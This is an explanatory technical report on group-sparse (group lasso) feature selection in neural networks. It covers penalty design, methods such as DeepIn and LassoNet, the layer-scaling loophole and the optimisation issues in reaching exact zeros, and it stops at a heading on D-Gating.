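# Group-Sparse Feature Selection in Neural Networks and the Interpretability of What They Learn

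## What group-sparse feature selection is

Group-sparse feature selection trains a neural network to use only some of its input measurements. An ordinary network that predicts a disease from the activity of 10,000 genes will use all 10,000 in every prediction, most of them only slightly. Adding a suitable penalty during training can set all the weights for most of those genes to exactly zero, so a laboratory using the network no longer needs to measure them. A similar penalty can reduce the number of quantities the network computes internally. Statisticians first devised the group lasso, the penalty used here, for regression. Researchers later applied it to neural networks, partly to save computation and measurement, and partly in the hope that smaller networks would be easier to understand.

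The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. In "feature selection" it usually means one measured quantity that goes into the network, such as a pixel or the activity of a gene. Elsewhere it means a quantity that the network computes. In this report, *input variable* refers to the measured quantity and *learned feature* refers to the computed one.

### Layers, losses and penalties

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer's weights form a table called the *weight matrix*, with one row for each neuron and one column for each incoming number. The entry in row 2 and column 5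 is the weight that connects input 5 to neuron 2. In the first layer, each column corresponds to one input variable.

Training is a search for good weights. A *loss* measures how far the network's predictions fall from the known answers: the squared error when the answer is a quantity, or, when it is a category, the cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives the correct category a lower probability. The training algorithm changes the weights in small steps that reduce the average loss over the examples. To favour weights of a certain kind, one adds a second term, and the algorithm then minimises

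average loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty is some measure of the size of the weights and λ, the *penalty strength*, fixes how much extra loss is worth accepting for a smaller penalty.

The most common penalty is the sum of the squared weights, known as weight decay. It pulls each weight toward zero with a strength proportional to the weight's size, so weights end up near zero but rarely at it. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed limiting the sum of the absolute values instead. This penalty, the *lasso*, pulls equally hard on large and small weights, so a weight that does too little to reduce the loss goes to exactly zero. For example, in a regression whose predictors are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the squared penalty divides every coefficient by the same factor, while the lasso subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each and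 stops at zero. Tibshirani used the lasso to predict the level of prostate-specific antigen in men about to have prostate surgery from eight clinical measures. It kept three: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles.

### From single weights to groups

In a linear regression with one coefficient per input variable, a zero coefficient removes the variable. In a neural network, each input variable has a separate weight to every neuron in the first layer. Pal and Singh (2026) point out in *Integrated Feature Selection for classification and Representation Learning with Group-Lasso Siamese Networks* that all of these weights must reach zero, or very nearly, to remove the variable. The ordinary lasso is an *entrywise penalty*, which acts on each weight without regard to the others in the set. It can set most of the weights to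 zero and still leave nearly every variable with at least one nonzero weight.

Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016), in *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, measured how many inputs a network still uses after training with an entrywise penalty. One test used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and a network with 400 neurons in its first layer. The penalty set 91% of the first-layer weights to zero. That left an average of about 36 of the 400 weights per pixel, and one is enough to keep a pixel in use. The network still used 658 of the 784 pixels, compared with 676 for a network trained with weight decay whose smallest weights were rounded to zero. On a second data set, 48 signals from an electric motor, the penalty set 51% of the first-layer weights to zero, and the network still used an average of 47.9 of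 the 48 inputs over repeated runs.

Statisticians had met the same difficulty earlier. A factor such as blood group enters a regression as several yes-or-no variables, and Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, observed that the lasso judges these one at a time and so often keeps more factors than necessary. Their remedy, whose formula they credit to work by Bakin in 1999, was to penalise each factor's coefficients together. This is the *group lasso*. Divide the weights into groups, take the Euclidean length of each group (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), and add up the lengths:

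group lasso penalty = ‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖ + … + ‖w_G‖.

Many authors also multiply each length by the square root of the number of weights in the group, to treat groups of different sizes comparably. If every group contains a single weight, the formula reduces to the lasso.

The group lasso keeps or removes a group of coefficients as a whole, while the lasso treats each coefficient separately. In the simple regression case with λ = 1, suppose the data alone would put a group's two coefficients at 0.3 and 1.2. The lasso subtracts 1 from each and stops at zero, which leaves 0 and 0.2, so the factor stays in the model because of one coefficient. The group lasso uses their joint length, about 1.24. In Yuan and Lin's solution, both coefficients become zero because this length is less than λ times the square root of the group size, about 1.41. If the data had put them at 0.3 and 4, the group lasso would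 have kept both and shrunk them by the same proportion, to 0.19 and 2.59, while the lasso would have given 0 and 3.

In a neural network, the natural group is the set of weights leaving one input variable, which form one column of the first weight matrix. *GRIP2* (2026), which presents a feature selection method, describes this column as a gate through which the variable enters the network. Scardapane and colleagues applied the group lasso to the outgoing weights of every input and hidden neuron, and in their larger tests added the ordinary lasso. On MNIST, the combined penalty reduced the number of pixels used to 582 and reached 97% test accuracy, the same accuracy as the lasso alone. It removed far fewer variables on the other two data sets, keeping 47.4 of 48 motor signals and 52.7 of 54 forest cover variables. Perhaps nearly all of those variables carry some information, or perhaps the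 penalty strength, 0.0001 in all three tests, was too low for those data sets. Grouping the weights makes it possible to remove a variable but does not guarantee that any will be removed.

### The model y = g(Bx)

A column penalty on the first layer deals with input variables. To deal with learned features in the same place, one can put an extra matrix in front of the network:

y = g(Bx).

Here x is the list of input variables, B is a matrix of weights, g is a neural network and y is the outcome to predict. Each row of B defines one learned feature, a weighted sum of the input variables, and the list of these sums, Bx, is the *representation*. The network g takes only Bx as input. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) introduces DeepIn, a method that uses this model with group lasso penalties on both the rows and the columns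 of B.

Suppose there are four input variables and three learned features, and training ends with these weights:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned feature 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Learned feature 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Learned feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three learned features are 2x₁ − x₃, x₁ + 3x₃ + 0.5x₄, and 0. The column under x₂ contains only zeros, so x₂ appears in none of them. Because the inputs reach g only through B, changing x₂ cannot change the prediction, and one can delete the column and stop collecting the variable. The bottom row is also all zeros, so learned feature 3 is 0 for every example and gives g no information. Deleting that row reduces the number of inputs to g from three to two, but x₁, x₃ and x₄ must still be measured because the other features use them. The zero under x₄ in the top row saves one multiplication but removes neither a learned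 feature nor the need for x₄, which learned feature 2 still uses. Deleting the zero column and the zero row reduces B from twelve weights to six, in two rows and three columns.

The number of rows and the number of columns can vary almost independently. A model may have one learned feature that adds up 10,000 genes, or three learned features that each pass one variable straight to g. Tan and colleagues start with as many rows as input variables, so B could in principle be the identity matrix, which copies x unchanged. The model would then be an ordinary network, y = g(x), so adding B does not reduce what the model can express.

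### Where the idea comes from

The equation is much older than its use with neural networks. Statisticians call it a *multi-index model*. In Bruna and Hsu's (2025) *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, the expected outcome depends on the inputs only through a few linear combinations, which an unknown "link function", corresponding to g, turns into a prediction. With only one combination, it is a single-index model. The goal of a related field, *sufficient dimension reduction*, is to find the smallest set of linear combinations that loses no information about the outcome. The combinations found by classical methods in that field usually involve every original variable, so the reduced data are hard to interpret and every variable must still be measured. Chen, Zou and Cook (2010) addressed this problem in *Coordinate-independent sparse sufficient dimension reduction and variable selection*.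 They noted that earlier methods, which put a lasso on the individual weights, screened elements of the matrix rather than variables. They instead penalised the length of each variable's set of weights, which is the column penalty, some years before it came into general use in deep networks.

Neural networks supply a flexible g and may find the right combinations with little help. In *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Xu and Yu (2025) generated data with ten input variables and an outcome equal to the cube of x₁ − 2x₂ plus a little noise. They then trained networks, restricting the first weight matrix to a limited number of independent directions. At every limit they tried, from one direction to ten, x₁ − 2x₂ lay almost entirely within the space the first layer learned. They also proved that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the first layer recovers the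 correct space when that space's dimension is known.

The data, however, determine only the space that the rows span, not the rows themselves. In the small example above, we can replace the two surviving learned features with their sum, 3x₁ + 2x₃ + 0.5x₄, and their difference, x₁ − 4x₃ − 0.5x₄. A slightly different g can recover the old pair from the new one and make exactly the same predictions. The variable x₂ is absent from both versions, so its removal does not depend on which we choose, but the weights in the rows do. A row penalty will favour one version over another based on the lengths of the rows, which have nothing to do with whether a sum makes sense to a doctor or an engineer.

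### What "interpretable" can mean

Papers on these methods often promise interpretability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word covers several distinct ideas, and for networks of the form g(Bx) three claims need separating:

- there are fewer input variables to look at;
- there are fewer learned features to look at;
- each learned feature means something to a person.

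When Tibshirani called the lasso's models interpretable, he meant that they had fewer predictors. One can check that claim by counting the nonzero columns of B, and the similar claim about learned features by counting the nonzero rows. Smaller counts improve what Lipton calls simulatability, a person's ability to take in the whole model at once and work through its calculations in reasonable time. They help only up to a point, because g is still a neural network and may have thousands of weights. They help most when only one or two learned features remain, because one can then draw the prediction as a curve or a surface, which is not possible with twenty.

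Meaning is closer to Lipton's other notion, decomposability, in which every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Having fewer input variables or learned features does not guarantee this, because even a weighted sum of three familiar measurements may not correspond to any named concept. The weights of a linear model can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Dropping variables can therefore change what the remaining weights appear to show.

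Compression may also make neurons harder to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data could store more concepts than they had dimensions by overlapping them, provided that each concept rarely appeared in the data. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina looked for this effect in a small language model trained on children's stories. The part of each layer they studied had 8,192 neurons, of which only eight could be active at a time. To score readability, they had another language model describe a neuron and then use the description to predict which passages would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with an eighth as many neurons and equal prediction loss. When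 the researchers trained a narrower layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a wide sparse one, each neuron in the narrower layer mixed about 150 of the originals.

That experiment limited how many neurons were active at once, rather than setting rows of a weight matrix to zero, and the judge was a machine. It cannot establish that a row penalty makes learned features harder to read. It does show that a model with far fewer neurons can have less readable ones, so a falling count is poor evidence of meaning. Tan and colleagues report that DeepIn finds patterns people can recognise, such as characteristic pen strokes in images of digits. The zeros in B cannot support that claim about meaning. Someone has to look at the surviving rows and test whether other people see the same thing in them.

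## Choosing the groups and where to apply the penalty

Before training with the group lasso, one must decide which weights to treat as a group and which layers to penalise. Some published methods penalise the whole network, others penalise only the first layer, and DeepIn penalises the rows and columns of a matrix placed in front of the network. These choices determine whether training can remove input variables, learned features or neurons deeper in the network. They also affect how easily the penalty can be reduced without removing any groups, because smaller weights in one layer and larger ones in the next can often produce the same predictions.

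### Every unit in every layer

Scardapane and colleagues form one group from the outgoing weights of each input variable or neuron. In the first layer's weight matrix, each group is the column for an input variable. In a later layer's matrix, it is the column for a neuron in the previous layer. (Their text calls these groups rows, but they are columns under their own equation for a layer.) Each neuron's bias is a group by itself. When all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, the neuron has no effect on later layers, so one can delete it and its incoming weights.

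These groups differ in size, so the penalty uses the square-root factor, with n the number of weights in a group:

√n₁ ‖w₁‖ + √n₂ ‖w₂‖ + … + √n_G ‖w_G‖.

In their MNIST network, a pixel has 400 outgoing weights, so its factor is 20, while a neuron in the last hidden layer has ten and a factor of about 3.2. The square root compensates for noise. Chance patterns in the training data pull each of an irrelevant unit's weights slightly away from zero, and the combined length of these pulls grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. The group stays at zero only while the penalty pulls harder. Without the factor, the penalty would pull equally on every group, and irrelevant units with many weights would survive more often than those with few.

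The factor also makes the penalty large when a unit has only one nonzero weight. For a pixel with one outgoing weight of 1 and 399 zeros, the penalty is 1 under the lasso and 20 under the weighted group lasso. If all 400 weights are 1/400, both penalties are 1. The group lasso thus discourages the pattern that the lasso produced on MNIST, where most weights were zero but most pixels were still in use.

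The group lasso, however, does not push individual weights to exactly zero within the groups it keeps. Scardapane and colleagues therefore add a lasso penalty of the same strength and call the sum the *sparse group lasso*. In their example, ten weights connect two inputs to five neurons. The lasso removes four scattered weights, the group lasso removes all five from one input, and the sparse group lasso removes those five and two more. In a test on 1,797 small images of digits, the group lasso produced fewer zero weights than the lasso. The sparse group lasso produced at least as many zero weights as any alternative and removed more pixels and neurons than the lasso.

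This layout suits anyone who wants a smaller network throughout. It needs no change to the architecture and only one penalty strength. On MNIST it kept 146 of the 800 hidden neurons, compared with 243 for the lasso. On the motor data it kept about 50 of 110 hidden neurons but nearly all of the 48 inputs, so a network can become much smaller without any selection of variables. The gain for interpretation is limited because a neuron deep in the network is not a weighted sum of input variables, and deleting it simplifies g without making the rows of B easier to read.

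Penalising several layers at once can also be unstable. In *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers*, Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang (2026) observed that a joint penalty tended to remove neurons in an avalanche once it began to act. Starting from a trained network and shrinking one hidden layer at a time gave a wider usable range of penalty strengths and fewer collapses than the joint penalty they tested.

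### The first layer only

Penalising the first layer is enough to select input variables, because they enter the network only there. Feng and Simon (2017), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, apply the sparse group lasso only to the first-layer weights. The group term removes variables, and the entrywise term encourages each neuron to use only a few of those that remain. They considered penalising the upper layers for sparsity as well, but noted that small networks usually perform better when there are very many variables. A small network has fewer upper-layer weights to remove. Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, keep the same groups but change the shape of the penalty so that it stops growing once a column's norm is large enough.

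Pal and Singh apply the column penalty to a *Siamese network*, which learns to compare examples instead of predicting an outcome. It consists of two identical networks with the same weights. Each takes one example of a pair and turns it into a shorter list of numbers, an *embedding*. The loss for a pair depends on the distance D between the two embeddings:

- for two examples of the same class, it is ½D²;
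- for two examples of different classes, it is ½(m − D²) when D² is less than a chosen margin m, and zero otherwise.

Training therefore pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart until they are far enough away. Pal and Singh add λ times the sum of the column lengths in the first layer. Because the twins share their weights, each variable has one column, and a short column weakens its influence on both embeddings. They rank the variables by column length, without waiting for any column to reach exactly zero, and pass the top 5%, 10% and so on to ordinary classifiers. This selection has the advantage of not depending on any one classifier, but someone else must decide where to cut the ranking.

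### A direct path for each variable

A column contains as many numbers as the first layer has neurons. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, reduce the decision about each variable to a single number. They add a direct path from the inputs to the output, so the prediction becomes

θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d + g(x),

where d is the number of input variables and g is an ordinary network. Training minimises the average loss plus λ(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|), under the condition that

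|w_kj| ≤ M |θ_j|

for every weight w_kj from variable j to a neuron k in the first hidden layer. If θ_j is zero, all of these weights must be zero, and the variable drops out of both parts of the model. If θ_j is 0.03 and M is 10, the default, none of them can exceed 0.3 in size.

The constant M sets the balance between the linear and nonlinear parts. When M = 0, the hidden layer receives no input and the model is Tibshirani's lasso. As M grows without limit, even a tiny direct weight allows hidden weights of any size, and the model becomes an ordinary network without a penalty. When the model has several outputs, each variable has several direct weights, and a group lasso on those weights selects the same variables for all outputs.

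LassoNet suits data in which most useful variables have at least a partly linear effect, because the linear path guides the selection. It can still select a variable whose effect is purely nonlinear, since a moderate θ_j permits hidden weights up to ten times its size, but the model must then include a direct weight for that variable that the prediction does not need. LassoNet selects among the raw input variables, which Lemhadri and colleagues acknowledge is a poor fit for images, where one pixel can show different things in different pictures. They suggest applying the same idea to learned features in future work.

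### Removing learned features

You can remove a learned feature by setting to zero either its incoming weights, which form a row of B, or its outgoing weights, which form a column of the next matrix. *Adaptive Group Lasso Neural Network Models for Functions of Few Variables* (Ho, Richardson and Tran, 2021) zeroes the outgoing weights. Its basic method selects input variables with an adaptive group lasso on the first-layer columns. It first trains a network with no penalty, then trains again and divides the penalty on each column by the square of the length that column had in the first round.

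They extended this to outcomes of the form g(Ax), where A is an unknown matrix with far fewer rows than columns. The first layer of the extended network computes weighted sums with no nonlinear function after them, so it serves as B. The penalty applies to the columns of the second matrix. A zero column disconnects one learned feature from the rest of the network, so the number of nonzero columns estimates how many features the outcome requires. No penalty applies to the first matrix, however, so every surviving feature can use every input variable, and the laboratory must still measure all of the variables.

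DeepIn handles both tasks in B itself. Tan and colleagues minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ L(g(Bxᵢ), yᵢ) + λ₁ Σₖ ‖row k of B‖ + λ₂ Σⱼ ‖column j of B‖ + λ₃ P(g),

where n is the number of examples and L is the loss. The second term removes learned features and the third removes input variables. The last term shrinks the network behind B, so that a representation with few features does not feed a needlessly large g. In its simplest form, P(g) is the sum of the absolute values of all weights in g. The version they use in practice adds a measure of depth:

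P(g) = Σ_l (‖W_l − I‖ + ‖a_l‖) + λ₄ × (sum of absolute weights in g).

Here W_l and a_l are the weight matrix and the constants of layer l, and I is the identity matrix. When W_l equals I and a_l is zero, the multiplication in that layer changes nothing.

B starts with d rows for d input variables, so it can be the identity matrix, and including it does not limit the functions the model can represent. With fewer rows, the inputs could always change in some direction without changing Bx, and the model would have to give the same prediction all along that direction. A model with four inputs and three learned features therefore cannot represent x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄². B does not add new functions either, because the first layer of g multiplies Bx by its own matrix W, and a network without B could use the product WB as its first matrix. The models with and without B therefore represent the same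 functions and differ only in where the penalty acts.

A square B can take a lot of memory. It has 614,656 weights for the 784 pixels of MNIST, and would need 2.3 billion for the 48,157 gene measurements in the Alzheimer's data that Tan and colleagues analysed. They first screened the genes individually and gave DeepIn 192 of them. Such a screen could remove a gene that matters only in combination with others, and no penalty on B could then recover it.

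Merging duplicate features lowers the row penalty but leaves the column penalty unchanged. Suppose two learned features are both x₁ + x₂. Each row has length 1.41, for a total of 2.83. If we replace the pair with a single feature, 1.41x₁ + 1.41x₂, and a row of zeros, the total row length falls to 2. Both columns keep their length of 1.41, and g can adjust to give the same predictions.

Neither penalty sets individual weights to zero inside the surviving rows and columns. The gradient of the penalties with respect to a weight w there is λ₁w divided by the Euclidean norm of its row, plus λ₂w divided by the Euclidean norm of its column, and it shrinks to zero as w does. Each remaining learned feature will therefore usually contain every remaining variable. On a data set about comments on blog posts, DeepIn kept an average of 11 learned features and about 31 of 280 variables, a large reduction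 that still leaves about 340 weights to interpret. Tan and colleagues suggest adding an entrywise penalty on B to help identify what each feature means. They also suggest grouping the columns of variables known to be related, since such prior knowledge is often available in biomedicine.

### The scaling loophole

The designs also differ in what they do about the weights outside the groups:

| Method | Groups | What it can remove | Penalty on the other weights |
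|---|---|---|---|
| Scardapane and colleagues | Outgoing weights of every input and neuron | Input variables, neurons | None left over; all layers have the group penalty |
| Feng and Simon | First-layer columns | Input variables | Squared weights |
| Luo and Halabi | First-layer columns | Input variables | Squared weights |
| Pal and Singh | First-layer columns | Input variables, by ranking | None |
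| Lemhadri and colleagues | One direct weight per variable | Input variables | None; a limit on first-layer weights |
| Ho and colleagues, extended version | Columns after a linear first layer | Learned features | None |
| Tan and colleagues | Rows and columns of B | Input variables, learned features | Absolute weights and depth |

The last column matters because a penalty on one layer depends on the size of that layer's weights, and size can be shifted from one layer to another. In the small matrix from the previous section, with learned features 2x₁ − x₃ and x₁ + 3x₃ + 0.5x₄, the column lengths are 2.24, 0, 3.16 and 0.5, which add up to 5.90. For an example with x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 2, the features equal 1 and 5. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 4 and 2, its sum is 14.

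Dividing every entry of B by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 changes the features to 0.1 and 0.5 and the weights to 40 and 20, so the sum is still 14. Every prediction stays the same, but the column penalty falls from 5.90 to 0.59. Dividing by 1,000 instead would bring it below 0.01. If the later layers' weights are unrestricted, the penalty can be made arbitrarily close to zero without worsening the fit or removing any variable. The objective can then get arbitrarily close to the loss of an unpenalised network, however large λ is.

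In g(Bx), an increase in the next matrix can offset a reduction in B with any kind of neuron, because there is no nonlinear function between the two matrices. In an ordinary first layer, whether this works depends on the neuron's nonlinear function. With a *ReLU*, which replaces negative values with zero, reducing the weights and the neuron's constant by the same factor reduces the output by that factor. DeepIn's neurons also square the result, so offsetting a tenfold reduction in one of its later layers would require a hundredfold increase in the next.

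Methods with the loophole still drop variables, probably because training stops after a limited number of steps. The group lasso pulls equally hard on short and long columns, so a weak column can reach zero before the later layers have grown enough to compensate. The number of variables kept can therefore depend on the starting weights and the length of training as well as on λ.

This matters more for some of the designs without a penalty on the other weights than for others. In the extended method of Ho and colleagues, the exchange is reversed, so the unpenalised first matrix can grow while the penalised second one shrinks. Pal and Singh's method has some protection because it uses only the order of the columns, which stays the same when all of them are divided by 10. One of its two versions has an additional weakness because its distance, based on Jaccard similarity, does not change when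 both embeddings shrink by the same factor. In a ReLU network, the first layer could therefore shrink without other weights growing to compensate.

Lemhadri and colleagues state that LassoNet needs no penalty on the hidden layers after the first. This is correct for removing a variable, because later layers cannot restore a variable whose first-layer weights are zero. But the network can still reduce the penalty without removing variables, even though no later layer can enlarge the direct path. Two ReLU neurons can reproduce any weighted sum, one passing on its positive values and the other its negative values, so a hidden layer with two spare neurons can take over most of the linear part. The direct weights and the first-layer weights can then all shrink together, within the limit set by M, while the later weights grow.

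### Closing the loophole

The usual remedy is to penalize large weights in the later layers as well. *GRIP2* explicitly describes the loophole and adds half of γ times the sum of the squared weights beyond the first layer, where γ is a second penalty strength. In the example, the next layer's weights of 4 and 2 have squares that add up to 20, so with λ and γ both equal to 1, the total penalty is 5.90 + 10 = 15.90. Dividing the first layer's weights by ten and multiplying the next layer's by ten now raises the total to 0.59 + 1,000 = 1,000.59.

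A smaller exchange may still pay. Write P for the sum of column lengths and Q for the sum of squared later weights. Dividing the first by c and multiplying the next layer by c gives a total of

λP/c + ½γc²Q,

which is lowest when c is the cube root of λP/(γQ). At that point the penalty equals 1.5 × (λP)^(2/3) × (γQ)^(1/3). It no longer vanishes, but it depends on γ as well as λ, and making γ a thousand times smaller makes it ten times smaller. With γ at 0.01 in the example, the best choice is to divide B by about 3. The squared term is therefore part of the selection method, and a paper that reports λ without γ has not said how strong its penalty was.

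Feng and Simon put a squared penalty on the upper layers, and Luo and Halabi put one on all the weights, with the stated aim of stopping this exchange. However, *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) shows that shifting scale among layers weakens the effect of weight decay, and more so in networks with more layers. To offset a tenfold reduction in the first layer of a ReLU network, a single later layer must grow tenfold, and its squared weights a hundredfold. If four later layers grow equally instead, each grows by a factor of 1.78 and its squared weights by a factor of only 3.2. A value of γ that works for a shallow network may therefore be too weak for a deep one.

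In the layout of Scardapane and colleagues, the next layer has its own group penalty, which rises tenfold when its weights do. DeepIn's full objective has a similar safeguard, a penalty on the absolute weights of g. But Tan and colleagues choose λ₁ and then λ₂ while λ₃ and λ₄ are still zero, so the loophole is open while they decide how many learned features and input variables to keep. The depth term does not fully close it afterwards, because as written it starts with the second matrix of g and omits the first, which multiplies Bx. Only the λ₄ term covers that matrix.

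Kulick and colleagues prevent rescaling between layers instead of penalizing it. They fix the combined length of each neuron's incoming weights and constant at 1, and apply the group lasso to its outgoing weights. Dividing the outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's output would require incoming weights of length 10, which the constraint forbids. A ReLU network can still express the same functions, because the outgoing weights can take any scale. They also prove that the best solutions match those of a particular joint penalty on both layers, apart from a rescaling of each neuron.

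Fixing the length of a neuron's incoming weights and penalizing the length of its outgoing weights can give the same penalty as penalizing both together. Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights of length 4 and outgoing weights of length 1. Half the sum of the squares is 8.5. Rescaling both to length 2 leaves the predictions unchanged and lowers this figure to 4, its minimum, which equals the product of the two lengths. If the incoming length is instead fixed at 1, the outgoing length must be 4, and the group lasso penalty is also 4. At the best scaling, ordinary weight decay on both layers therefore acts as a group lasso on whole neurons. It does not do the same for input variables, because each variable's column in the first weight matrix contains weights to all the neurons in that layer. The method of Kulick and colleagues does not reduce the number of inputs either. Selecting variables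 would still require a column penalty on the first matrix.

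## Training until whole rows and columns are exactly zero

Once the groups are chosen and the scaling loophole is closed, the best solutions of the objective contain whole rows and columns of zeros. The usual training algorithm does not reach those zeros on its own and leaves columns of very small weights, so their variables stay in the network.

### Why gradient descent stops short

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient of the objective, times a step size η, from the weights. For a nonzero group of weights w, the gradient of the penalty λ‖w‖ is λw/‖w‖, which has length λ however short w is. At w = 0 this formula divides zero by zero, and the penalty has no gradient.

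Suppose a group has a single weight that doesn't affect the loss, with λ = 1 and η = 0.1. Each step moves the weight by 0.1 in the direction of zero. Starting from 0.23, it goes to 0.13, then 0.03, then −0.07, and then alternates between 0.03 and −0.07 indefinitely. A smaller step keeps the weight closer to zero, but it lands exactly on zero only by coincidence.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Selection for Neural Networks Using Group Lasso Regularization*, warned of this oscillation and proposed four smoothed versions of the penalty. One simple smoothing replaces ‖w‖ with √(‖w‖² + ε²) for some small ε, which rounds off the sharp point at zero. This stops the oscillation, but the penalty now has zero slope at w = 0, so even a small loss gradient moves the group away from zero.

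Weights can also converge to a solution without ever having its zeros. Huang and Lee (2021), in *Training Structured Neural Networks Through Manifold Identification and Variance Reduction*, give the example of two algorithms approaching the solution (1, 0, 0). After t steps, one has reached (1 + 1/t, 0, 0) and the other (1, 1/t, 1/t), where the last two weights keep shrinking but never reach zero.

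The problem appears in practice too. In *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025) trained models that pass each of 20 variables through its own small network and add up the outputs. Only five of the variables affected the outcome. They counted a variable as removed if its weights had a combined length below 0.001, but direct training on the group lasso did not shrink the weights that far.

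### Cutting off short groups

The simplest remedy is to train anyway and then set the short groups to zero. Tan and colleagues do this in DeepIn, using *subgradient descent*, which follows the ordinary gradient wherever one exists and substitutes a permitted value, usually zero, where none does. Each step of their algorithm draws a small random batch of examples, computes the loss and the penalties, and updates B and g. When truncation is due, it also sets to zero every row of B with length at most τ₁, every column with length at most τ₂, and every weight in g with size at most τ₃.

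A group set to zero during training can grow back at the next step, because the loss still has a gradient with respect to its weights. So the algorithm must either set groups to zero after the last update or hold the removed groups at zero.

The thresholds are hard to justify. They must be larger than the band in which an irrelevant group oscillates. In the example above, 0.01 would be too small to remove the weight, while 0.1 would be large enough. The band grows with the step size η, so changing η may require changing the threshold τ. The objective sets no upper limit on τ, and the number of variables the method reports depends on which value above the band is chosen.

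The same scaling that weakens the penalty can also change which variables a threshold removes. The small matrix B from the first section has column lengths of 2.24, 0, 3.16 and 0.5, so a threshold of 0.1 keeps three variables. The tenfold rescaling from the previous section changes no prediction but reduces the lengths to 0.224, 0, 0.316 and 0.05, so the same threshold also removes x₄.

A threshold is fairly harmless when the lengths fall into two clear clusters, one near zero and one far from it, but there may be no such gap. Kolb and colleagues applied the group lasso directly to the 72 attention heads of a small language model (a head is a block of weights that combines information from different positions in the text). As they raised λ, the longest and shortest heads became similar in length. They then pruned the shortest heads, choosing the best λ for each number removed, and accuracy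 still fell after far fewer removals than with their own method. Before relying on a threshold, it is worth sorting the column lengths and checking how the count changes when τ is ten times larger or smaller.

### The proximal step

A *proximal* method handles the loss and the penalty separately. It first takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss alone, which moves the group to some point v. It then replaces v with the w that minimises

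½‖w − v‖² + ηλ‖w‖.

The first term keeps w close to v and the second shortens it. *Beyond L1* (2022) includes a short proof that the solution points in the same direction as v. All vectors of a given length have the same penalty, and the one nearest to v is the one that points the same way. That leaves only the length r to find, by minimising ½(r − ‖v‖)² + ηλr. The best r is ‖v‖ − ηλ, or zero if that is negative, so

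w = max(0, 1 − ηλ/‖v‖) × v.

Suppose ηλ = 1. The column (3, 4) has length 5, so the formula multiplies it by 0.8 and gives (2.4, 3.2). The column (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, which is less than 1, so both of its weights become exactly zero.

A column at zero also tends to stay there. If the loss has gradient c with respect to that column, the gradient step moves it to −ηc, and the proximal step returns it to zero whenever ‖c‖ ≤ λ, regardless of the step size η. A variable therefore stays out of the network unless changing its weights could reduce the loss at a rate greater than λ, and there is no τ to choose.

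In *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, Dinh and Ho (2020) trained this way for 20,000 passes through the data and could read off the selected variables without a cut-off. But exact zeros don't guarantee a correct selection. In 100 simulated data sets with 50 input variables, ten of them relevant, the plain group lasso never selected exactly those ten.

Long training may be unavoidable, because each proximal step reduces a group's norm by only ηλ. If η and λ are both 0.001, a column with norm 1 and zero loss gradient takes a million steps to reach zero. *Only Train Once* (2021) cites this dependence on the step size as one reason that proximal methods often produce few zero groups in deep networks.

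Popular optimisers such as Adam add a complication, because they give every weight its own step size ηᵢ. The proximal problem then weights each squared difference by 1/ηᵢ, and the solution no longer points in the direction of v. Setting the slope to zero gives

wᵢ = vᵢ × r/(r + ηᵢλ),

where r is the length of w, still unknown. A computer can find r numerically from the condition that the squares of vᵢ/(r + ηᵢλ) add up to 1. If no positive r satisfies it, the whole group is zero. Deleu and Bengio (2021), in *Structured Sparsity Inducing Adaptive Optimizers for Deep Learning*, derived such weighted steps for two group penalties and proved that solving them approximately preserves the existing convergence guarantees.

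### Noise from small batches

Networks usually train on small random batches, so the gradient at each step is an estimate. Suppose λ = 1 and a column at zero has a true loss gradient of length 0.8. The column should stay at zero because 0.8 is less than λ. But if one batch gives a gradient of length 1.3 and η is 0.01, the column moves from zero to a length of 0.003. Later batches will probably bring it back, but by then other columns will have left zero. The list of selected variables can therefore depend on when training stops.

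Huang and Lee show that a method can avoid this if the noise in its gradient estimates approaches zero during training. Their algorithm, RMDA, keeps a weighted sum of all the gradients so far, in which random errors from different batches tend to cancel. At each step, it subtracts the scaled sum from the starting weights and takes a proximal step with a penalty scaled to match. It then moves the current weights part or all of the way toward the result.

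They prove that if the results of these proximal steps converge to a solution, then from some step onward their zero groups are exactly the same as that solution's. The proof requires, among other conditions, that no zero group is on the borderline, where its loss gradient has length exactly λ. The guarantee concerns whichever solution training approaches, and another solution might have different zeros. In their experiments, RMDA produced more zero groups than existing methods without reducing validation accuracy.

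### D-Gating: turning the penalty into weight decay

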